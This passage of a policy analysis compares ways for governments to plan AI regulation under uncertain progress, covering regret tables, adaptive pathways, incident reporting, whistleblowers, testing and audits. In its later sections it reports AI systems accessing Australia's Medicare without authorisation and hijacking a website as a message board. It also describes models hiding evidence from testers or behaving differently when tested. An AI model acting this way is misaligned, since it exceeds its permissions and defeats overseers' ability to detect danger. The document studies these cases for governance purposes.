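Delays in adopting useful AI harm people, even when nobody can identify who was harmed. In the Swedish trial, AI screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening. Some of these would never have caused harm, and doctors would have found others later, so the figure is not a count of lives saved. It is still a reason for a health ministry to justify each extra year of evaluation.

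The researchers published interim safety results in 2023, after 80,000 women had taken part, and the final comparison more than two years later. A ministry could have used the interim results to start screening with AI in a few regions while the trial continued. Waiting for the final comparison would have been safer for the ministry's reputation, but it isn't clear that it would have been safer for patients.

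Haste can also harm people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated formula, much simpler than AI, to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly income from their annual tax records. It had also removed most of the human checks that caught mistakes. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and a royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

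People who lose trust in one deployment may refuse the next. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the rushed announcement of the Navier-Stokes result. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. If many did, OpenAI would lose some of the people best able to check its results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have delayed the other manuscripts but not the most reliable ones.

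A rough calculation can show whether delaying a launch for a trial would cost more than skipping the trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claims assistant would be worth £2 million a month to a benefits agency, so a six-month trial would forgo £12 million. Without the trial, a serious fault might cause £30 million of damage and lead the public to reject the assistant for two years, losing another £48 million. If the trial would reliably catch the fault, it is worth running when the chance of a fault is above about 15% (12 ÷ 78). If the chance is 5%, the agency should probably launch without the trial.

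If a benefits agency starts by using AI to decide one claim in twenty, and lets claimants ask for a person to decide again, a fault would do far less damage and most claimants would never be affected by it. The agency would also learn from real claims, which are messier than test cases. This approach works only for mistakes the agency can reverse. It can repay a claimant whose benefit it wrongly stopped, but repayment may come too late for someone who has already lost their home, so staff should keep making decisions to stop benefits for longer than decisions to grant them.

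## Testing policy levers against several futures

A policy lever is any measure a government can take, such as a reporting duty, a spending programme or an export control. A government can work out on paper how each lever would perform if AI progress stalled, continued or accelerated, and compare the results. It can't run a real trial across these futures, because only one will happen. A lever is robust if it does acceptably well in every future considered, even if it is the best choice in none.

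Governments more often start with a forecast. They rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "predict-then-act" and gives pandemic influenza as a cautionary example. Influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with Covid. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that forecasts can also hold up planning, because people who can't agree on the forecast may never agree on a plan.

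### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out an alternative, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts take a proposed plan and search for the futures in which it fails:

1. List the goals, the available levers and the main uncertainties.
2. Build a model, usually on a computer, that estimates how a plan performs in a given future.
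3. Run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each combining the uncertainties differently.
4. Find out what the failures have in common.
5. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, then run it again.

None of these steps requires estimating probabilities. People may still have to argue about likelihood at the end, but only the likelihood of the conditions that would make the plan fail, which is a much narrower argument than one about the whole future.

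RAND researchers later used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. Managers could then discuss remedies for that combination, such as recycling more water, without first agreeing on how much the climate would change.

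Water planners can build a model from decades of measurements. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects courts, jobs or security, so AI planners mostly have to replace step 2 with scores that people assign by judgement. The method still helps them find out which judgements the decision depends on.

### A regret table

Suppose a government is choosing among three policy levers. It could build the capacity to evaluate AI models and require developers to report to the evaluators, it could license frontier models strictly, or it could wait. Officials score each choice in three possible futures, where 0 means no net benefit. All the scores are invented.

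| Lever | Stall | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity with reporting | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Strict licensing | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Waiting | 4 | −2 | −10 |

Licensing scores badly in a stall because firms bear its costs for little benefit. Waiting is the best choice in a stall and a disaster if progress accelerates. To compare the levers, officials can calculate how much they would regret each choice:

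regret = best score available in that future − score of the chosen lever

| Lever | Regret in a stall | Regret if progress continues | Regret if it accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity with reporting | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict licensing | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Waiting | 0 | 8 | 18 | 18 |

A government that wants to limit its largest possible regret would choose evaluation with reporting, which would leave it at most 3 points worse off than the best available choice in any of the three futures.

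Officials who prefer probabilities can ask how confident they would need to be in a given future to choose differently. Waiting has a higher average score than evaluation only if they put the chance of a stall above 80%, and that threshold rises if they give acceleration any chance. Licensing has a higher average than evaluation if they rule out a stall and put acceleration above 40%. If they give a stall a 20% chance, acceleration must be above 56%. Evaluation therefore has a higher average than licensing for two officials who put acceleration at 10% and 35%, so they can choose between the two policies without settling that disagreement.

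Another rule is to require a minimum score in every future. If the minimum is 0, only evaluation with reporting qualifies. This rule is closer to the ordinary meaning of "robust" and easier to explain to a minister than regret. But it ignores how much better another lever might have done.

Real policies won't always rank this clearly, and anyone who favours waiting will dispute the −10. But *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, published by RAND in 2026, argues that the wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to make society better able to withstand shocks. It favours resilience as the main goal of policy because experts disagree so widely about the pace of progress.

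### Levers that depend on one another

Evaluation scores 5 in the accelerating future only if somebody can act on the reports. Suppose the evaluators find that a new model is dangerous but nobody has the legal power to delay its release. The danger would grow despite their accurate reports, and the score might fall to −2. Evaluation's regret in that future would be 8 − (−2) = 10, and licensing, with a largest regret of 8, would become the better choice.

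The evaluations are equally good in both cases. The ranking changed because the table didn't include the power to act on a bad report. Officials need to find out whether anyone has that power. They don't need to settle whether evaluation should score 3 or 5 if progress accelerates, because any score above 0 keeps it ahead.

Scoring packages of levers is therefore safer than scoring single ones. The government could combine evaluation with a standby power to stop a release, which it would use only if evaluators found a serious danger. Suppose that writing and maintaining this power lowers the score by 1 point in the stalled and continuing futures but keeps it at 5 in the accelerating one. The package would score 1, 5 and 5, and its largest regret would be 3, well below the 10 for evaluation alone and the 8 for licensing.

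Scoring every package soon becomes impractical. Five levers that a government can either adopt or leave out make 32 possible packages, and testing each against the nine official British and OECD scenarios would take 288 scores. Officials can reduce the work by identifying what else must be in place for each lever to succeed, then scoring only the packages that meet those conditions.

Such gaps may already exist. Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident-reporting laws in the EU, California and New York each assume that the state can trace, contain and repair what companies report. One organisation's plan can also depend on what another does. For example, a developer might rely on a cloud company to cut off a model in an emergency, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. To reveal such mismatches, Mengesha proposes a registry in which a public authority sets out scenarios,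 and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file what they would do in each. Companies may resist, since a published plan limits their freedom to negotiate later.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dependence between whole fields of policy. They argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside advanced AI only if society builds institutions that make this possible, and that building them requires enough stability between rival powers.

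### Writing out what happens next

Writing a story about a policy might reveal a missing power that nobody has thought of, which a table of scores can't do. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people who propose a policy write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. As they write, they should keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan in detail, unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures.

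Suppose that, under the reporting duty, a developer reports in March that its new model hides evidence from testers. Government evaluators confirm this in April. A competitor is two months behind, and the developer wants to release the model in May. If the evaluators can only write a letter in response, the drafter knows before parliament votes that the law needs to give them another power.

AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, lists six faults that this exercise can expose:

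- The proposal appeals to a value nobody opposes, such as democratic control of AI, without describing what anyone would do.
- It relies on a poor analogy, such as proposing retraining because workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation.
- It stops at a goal such as beating China to advanced AI, and doesn't say what the winner would do next.
- It assumes that people or countries will ignore their own interests, for example that no party to a treaty will look for a way around it.
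- Its parts are inconsistent.
- It misses the main problem. Strict liability might discourage some risky releases, but it would do little about a company that is using a possibly misaligned model internally while a competitor catches up.

The group wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. So earlier in the story it added an emergency programme to develop that technology, and it changed its present priorities to match.

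AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group recommends the deal and does not predict that it will happen, but it does claim to predict what would follow if governments made it. That prediction is the more useful test of the policy, though the same people wrote both the plan and the story in which it works. A ministry could get a more demanding test by asking an opponent of its policy to write what happens after the policy is adopted.

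Detail can also mislead. AI Futures Project warns that people judge an event more likely after imagining it vividly, and that a polished story can make its author overconfident about parts that remain confused. A reader commented on the essay that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be the least realistic one. Scrutiny is a good way to find reasons a policy would fail, but a story in which the policy succeeds is much weaker evidence that it would.

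### Adaptive pathways

The regret table treats policy as a single choice, although governments can usually change course. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method for planning a sequence of choices, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first identify the conditions in which each measure would stop meeting its goal. A sea wall might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another. They then draw the possible routes from each measure to the next, like a metro map, and remove those that lead to a dead end. They choose a first measure that leaves good routes open, and decide what to monitor so that they can switch in time.

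Dutch planning for the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, shows how this can avoid unnecessary construction. In 2008 a state committee proposed letting the lake rise by up to 1.5 metres by 2100, so that water could keep draining into a rising sea without pumps. Communities around the lake would have had to rebuild dikes and harbours for a rise in sea level that might have been smaller or later than expected. In 2014 the government chose to keep the average winter lake level until 2050 and install pumps in the dam that separates the lake from the sea, while leaving open a smaller rise in the lake after 2050. The Dutch review such decisions every six years and can add pumping capacity in stages.

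A six-year review would be far too slow for AI, and the time needed to switch levers becomes a large part of the problem. Suppose evaluation with reporting is adequate until AI agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This threshold is invented. If a licensing system takes 18 months to set up, officials must start well before AI reaches it:

time horizon at which to start = threshold ÷ growth during the delay

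Officials must start switching when the time horizon reaches about 337 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 88 hours if it doubles every four months. If parliament had already passed the licensing law and left it dormant, switching would take only six months, and they could wait until about 707 hours even at the faster pace. All three values are far above the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026. Officials who planned to use this signal to decide when to switch would need a better test first, or they would have to start without one.

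RAND applied similar reasoning to American foreign policy in "Freedom of Action", a strategy it published in September 2026. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, RAND researcher Matt Chessen (2026) argues that committing to one approach to superintelligence too early or too late closes off others, so the United States should build the means to pursue several.

The strategy compares seven approaches, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The United States could try to dominate AI development, develop it jointly with other countries including China, or prepare society through voluntary commitments and incident reporting. It could seek a global moratorium, or halt its own frontier development and force others to stop. It could accelerate development and rely on markets to produce safety. If everything else failed, it could build protected settlements where some people might survive.

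Which approach makes sense depends on five unknowns: how close serious danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress one another's AI programmes. For example, a moratorium depends on countries agreeing to hold back, while forcing others to stop requires the ability to suppress their programmes. RAND suggests funding work now that several approaches need, including AI safety research, ways to verify agreements, modernised security agencies and plans for responding to crises.

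Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American strategy is mostly to accelerate AI progress. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes. Anthropic would gain from some of the proposed spending, but his criticism doesn't depend on that.

Keeping options open is hard because preparing for one can weaken another. If the United States developed better ways to destroy foreign AI programmes, China might be less willing to share its research. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a separate RAND proposal, also seeks to preserve long-term options, but gives priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. Officials can use that priority to choose between conflicting options.

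### Sorting policies by timing

A government with dozens of possible levers can't draw a pathway for each. Sarma and colleagues offer a quicker method, which is to separate policies that are useful in every future from those that make sense only if AI progresses at a certain pace. The table combines this distinction with their advice, mentioned earlier, to match policies to stages of AI progress.

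| Kind of policy | Examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in all futures | Technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of trends, forums for international coordination | Now |
| Dependent on timing | Aggressive safety requirements if advanced AI is near; a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is distant | When evidence supports the assumption, with regular reviews |
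| Matched to capability | Security measures against dangerous abilities | When a model first shows the ability, before release if possible |
| Continuous investment | Research, computing infrastructure, training of specialists | Steadily, whatever the forecasts |
| Matched to observed economic effects | Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change, using systems built beforehand |

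The policies in the first row build capacities that governments can redirect. A team that can test today's language models could probably learn to test a different kind of AI, but a rule written for one technical design may become useless when developers abandon that design. Research and training belong in a separate row because they take years to produce results, so stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes much of the money spent on them.

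Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A model that can find software flaws is a reason both for new security measures and for investing in defence. For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be far worse than building an evaluation team too early.

That argument can justify almost any precaution if nobody limits it, as they also point out. Every additional safety measure looks like a small burden compared with a catastrophe. The harms of a bad rule are harder to see, since they include the small firms that never start and the research that nobody does. The regret table helps because officials have to write down how much harm a lever would do if progress stalls, such as the −4 for licensing.

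Language models drafted most of the RAND report, under human direction and with human fact-checking. The report's grouping of policies is untested. It gives reasons for putting each policy in a group but does not score policies against specified scenarios, so officials should treat the grouping as a first guess about which levers are robust.

### A pilot with 13 capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues did attempt the scoring, in a pilot published in August 2026. They asked what capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis, so their results concern emergency response and not laws that might prevent a crisis.

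The team began with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three features with two possible values each. A cyberattack, for example, could be intended or unintended, come from a few actors or many, and proceed with or without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations and, where several fitted, chose the most severe. The full library has 28 scenarios.

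The team described each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. It then asked three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether it was indispensable. A capability that met no need got no further rating. The team rated the others from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and for harm to third parties.

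A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

| Rule | What counts as a success in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability helps at least moderately and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It stops the crisis from unfolding and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least moderately and costs the state only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least moderately and nothing can replace it |
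| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. But four of the five rules count any capability that is at least moderately effective, so some of this agreement follows from how the team defined the rules. Under the fifth, which counts only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions succeeded in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems succeeded in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

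The ratings also suggest that governments can't improvise much, because only one of the 13 capabilities the team rated seemed generally available without preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail. Fewer capabilities were indispensable in biological scenarios, and existing institutions could provide more of what was needed.

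These results are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Filling the whole table once would take 1,820 assessments, and each would need several raters. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. A government could repeat the exercise with its own emergency planners, starting with the capabilities that scored well under both the no-regret and load-bearing rules.

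### The weights hidden in a list of scenarios

The pilot gives every scenario equal weight, so the make-up of the library becomes an "implicit weighting", as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. For example, their loss-of-control scenarios differ in whether AI has already begun to improve itself recursively. If the team includes a scenario for every combination of features, half of those scenarios will involve recursive self-improvement. Counting successes across them then amounts to assuming a 50% chance of it, although nobody has argued for that probability.

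In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 national planning scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, so the resulting list favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorism over those for other disasters.

Regret tables also depend on which scenarios are included. Repeating a scenario doesn't change the largest regret, but leaving one out can. If officials had dropped the stall from the invented table as too unlikely, the largest regret would be 2 for licensing and 3 for evaluation, so licensing would rank first.

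Adding an option can also change which lever wins, even if nobody would choose the new option. Suppose an adviser adds a complete halt to AI development, with invented scores of −12, −6 and 14. The halt loses because its largest regret is 16. But it raises the best available score in the accelerating future from 8 to 14, which raises the largest regret for evaluation to 9. The largest regret for licensing stays at 8, so licensing now wins, although neither lever's scores have changed.

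Officials can make this problem visible, though they can't remove it. They could publish the features they used to choose the scenarios, as the pilot does, and let opponents of each lever add one future in which they expect it to fail. They should then recalculate the result several times, leaving out a different scenario or option each time. If any omission changes which option ranks first, officials should tell ministers about it when they make the recommendation.

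### What opposed camps agree on

Another test of a lever's robustness is whether people who expect very different futures want it. *AI 2027*, which members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor expected change to take decades. In July 2025, some of the people behind the two works attended a workshop to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find few.

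They explain the result in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). Both camps support these measures:

- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI development and evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training.
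- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal protection to test models.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Research on alignment deserves investment, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the only defence.
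- Governments should generally help useful AI to spread, and should watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret.

Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with *AI 2027* about what would be enough. They think other ways of controlling AI can manage its effects even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail against systems that greatly surpass people, so it considers solving alignment essential in the long run. The article endorses neither a licensing system nor a pause.

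The agreement is useful because each camp would presumably rate these measures well in the future it expects. Looking for measures that work in both futures is more useful than basing policy on a compromise forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and a policy designed for moderately fast progress might suit neither future.

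Only a handful of people reached this agreement, and shared beliefs can be wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 already make that doubtful, at least for mathematics. Their list overlaps with the policies that RAND considers useful in all futures, but this is not independent confirmation, since RAND thanks both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* writers, for comments on its report.

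### When robust means weak

Most of the agreed measures help people find out what is happening. They waste little if AI progress stalls, are useful if it continues, and draw few objections. If progress accelerates, they may change very little, for example when evaluators can only write a letter. A government that insists on levers acceptable in every future and to every camp may end up with a set of harmless measures that could not stop a disaster. The pilot found the same tension, since mobilising institutions was useful in almost every future but rarely decisive.

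One response is for the government to keep one list of robust levers to adopt now and another of a few decisive levers to prepare but not use, because they would be too costly or intrusive in most futures. The second list may be short. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that only the worst scenarios required, they found a single family, the containment of computing resources, models, deployed systems and the infrastructure around them. That finding comes from the same 13 capabilities, so a fuller study might well add others.

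Preparing a decisive lever also creates the risk that someone will misuse it. A government with the power to shut down AI systems could use it to stop a dangerous model, or to silence a newspaper that depends on AI. Officials should include at least one future in which the people holding the power abuse it, and score the lever in that future too. If it scores badly, they can test a version that requires a court to approve each use within days, and see how useful it would still be in an emergency.

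## Reporting, testing and auditing requirements

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. METR could study the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic then decided which evidence to redact. Six policies would make governments less dependent on companies' goodwill: published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, government testing, independent audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. These policies help only if accurate information reaches someone who can still act on it, because none of them prevents harm directly.

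### Current and proposed rules

American states have acted faster than Congress, which has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The table shows the situation as of 4 December 2026.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
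| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus independent audits | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI safety | A state framework for their work | Signed; agencies have orders to implement it early |
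| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State register, with standards of independence | Signed; agencies have orders to implement it early |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, also risk testing and incident reports "without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
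| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Voluntary |
| California proposals of November 2026 | Large frontier developers, possibly others | State safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, most incident reports within 48 hours | Recommendations; legislators are drafting bills |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developers | Outside verification, wider incident reporting, audits of AI that develops AI | Outline published on 19 November |

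SB 813 and AB 1405 create a supply of qualified auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the November proposals would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, who leaves office in January, plans to order state agencies to prepare for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

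A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that strongly supports the proposals. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority. They could also pass it by a simple majority in a special session, and it would then take effect about three months after the session ended.

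The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in Congress in July. A revised version, outlined in November, would add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. A week after the outline appeared, there was still no bill text, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

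The new Congress will have Democratic majorities, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win that many votes, while stronger measures probably could not.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework describes how a developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, review it every year and follow it. Most already had a framework, so the requirement adds little burden, and little would be wasted if AI progress stalled. Its main benefit is that California's attorney general can now enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the embarrassment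 of a lawsuit may deter more than the penalty.

Developers still choose their own thresholds, though. Mengesha and colleagues observe that these differ substantially between companies and that no one can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. If progress continues at its recent pace, officials will be able to learn from a framework what a company intends to do, but they will need other evidence to find out whether it has done so.

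If progress accelerates, the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses only internally. *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Between summaries, the time horizon of frontier models would grow about 1.7 times if it doubled every four months, and about 2.8 times if it doubled every two months. California's November proposals would add a quarterly report on how companies divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research carefully, or companies could relabel the work.

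### Incident reports and the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally run from the date of discovery. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, which was 40 days after discovery if it found the access on 1 August and 10 days after if it found it on 31 August. A 15-day limit like California's would have made no difference if the discovery came on or after 26 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 3 September at the latest, and the 48-hour limit that California is considering would have required one by 2 September.

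At least 44 of the 84 days, and possibly 74, passed before OpenAI knew. A shorter reporting deadline would not have saved any of that time. A duty to keep logs and check them promptly might have saved more time, and officials could enforce it by asking companies to state in every incident report when the event happened and when they noticed it.

The American deadlines also probably would not have applied. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Unauthorised access to a health system, with nobody hurt, would probably fall outside all of these. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which might cover such a case, but the report would go to Brussels. Under Australian privacy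 law, the organisation that holds the data must report a serious breach, but if it had not noticed the access, it had nothing to report until OpenAI told it.

California's proposals come closer, since they would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. But companies would report it to California, and Australia would have gained more from a rule requiring developers to notify the victim directly within the same two days.

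Definitions can also exclude important incidents in other ways. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only for incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that company officials knew about the hijacking for weeks before it became public in September.

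Incident reporting is worth having whether AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates. If progress stalled, few new kinds of incident would appear and reporting would cost little. Reporting would probably help most if progress continued, because comparable reports over several years would show whether harm was growing faster than use. If progress accelerated, reports of small failures could still give warning, but a report filed after an irreversible failure would come too late to help.

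### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger long before a company reports it. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem by chance. The state's advisers recommend extending these protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

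Federal proposals offer patchier protection for whistleblowers. A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. It would have done little for someone who reported a dangerous but legal practice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI, an advocacy group. A separate whistleblower bill has been in a House committee since May 2025.

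In October OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them, who believes the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This is one side of a dispute that an outsider cannot judge. A good whistleblower law would let such a person take the complaint to a body that could examine the company's records.

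Whistleblower protection is probably the least burdensome of the six levers, so it is easy to justify even if progress stalls. It is especially useful if progress accelerates, because companies may then keep their best models internal, where only employees see them. But employees can report only what they understand. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people may be able to recognise problems just as those problems become more serious.

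### Government testing

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, mostly test models with the developers' agreement. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model without that agreement when the company's information is insufficient. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

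The draft SAFE AI Act, an American bill, would go further still by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

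Money is a more immediate problem. CAISI had an appropriation of $15 million in June, when Rep. Trahan's office (2026) proposed $100 million a year. By mid-November, four American developers had released 44 major models in 2026. CAISI's whole budget would have come to about $340,000 per model. The main expense is the staff who design the tests and interpret the results. Computing is a small part of the cost, since a typical run on AISI's hardest network cost at most a few hundred dollars.

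Once every new model passes a test, institutes can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous or how fast the danger is growing. Two models have already broken through the test network in every completed run. Institutes should therefore start work on a harder test while the best models still fail the current one, and publish how many of their tests still distinguish the leading models.

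When a model recognises that it is being tested, its scores may look normal, which makes this failure harder to notice. One sign is that the model behaves differently in tests than in records of real use. Another is a mention of being tested in its written reasoning, though the absence of such remarks proves little. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Evaluators therefore need access to real usage records, with personal details removed, as well as to the model.

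If AI progress stalls, test results remain useful, and evaluators could catch up and improve their methods. If growth continues, evaluators would need a steady supply of new tests and larger budgets. If progress accelerates, a government institute might be the only public body able to report that something had changed, but its results could be out of date within weeks. Testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would then be far more useful than testing before public release.

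### Independent audits

An audit can cover more than a test can, including a company's security, its staffing and whether it follows its own framework. California, New York and Illinois all have laws that regulate frontier developers directly, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits. The July FRONTIER Act would have had the federal government license organisations to judge whether each very large developer's framework was adequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because methods change. That is a good reason to keep test procedures out of a statute, though without them the quality of an audit depends largely on the auditor.

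Audits can go out of date before they are finished. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its assessment of the next version on 9 November. An audit that began with the first and took more than ten weeks would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Officials can detect this problem by recording whether the model in each audit report is still the company's most capable one. An audit of how a company makes decisions would go out of date more slowly, so a regulator could combine yearly audits of procedures with quick checks of each new model.

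Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies so that the companies continue to work with them. California's advisers suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise.

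Experimental evidence suggests that such a change can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. AI audits are harder to recheck because there is no equivalent of measuring smoke from a chimney, but a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. If companies nearly always passed with the auditor they chose and often failed with the second team, the regulator would know something was wrong.

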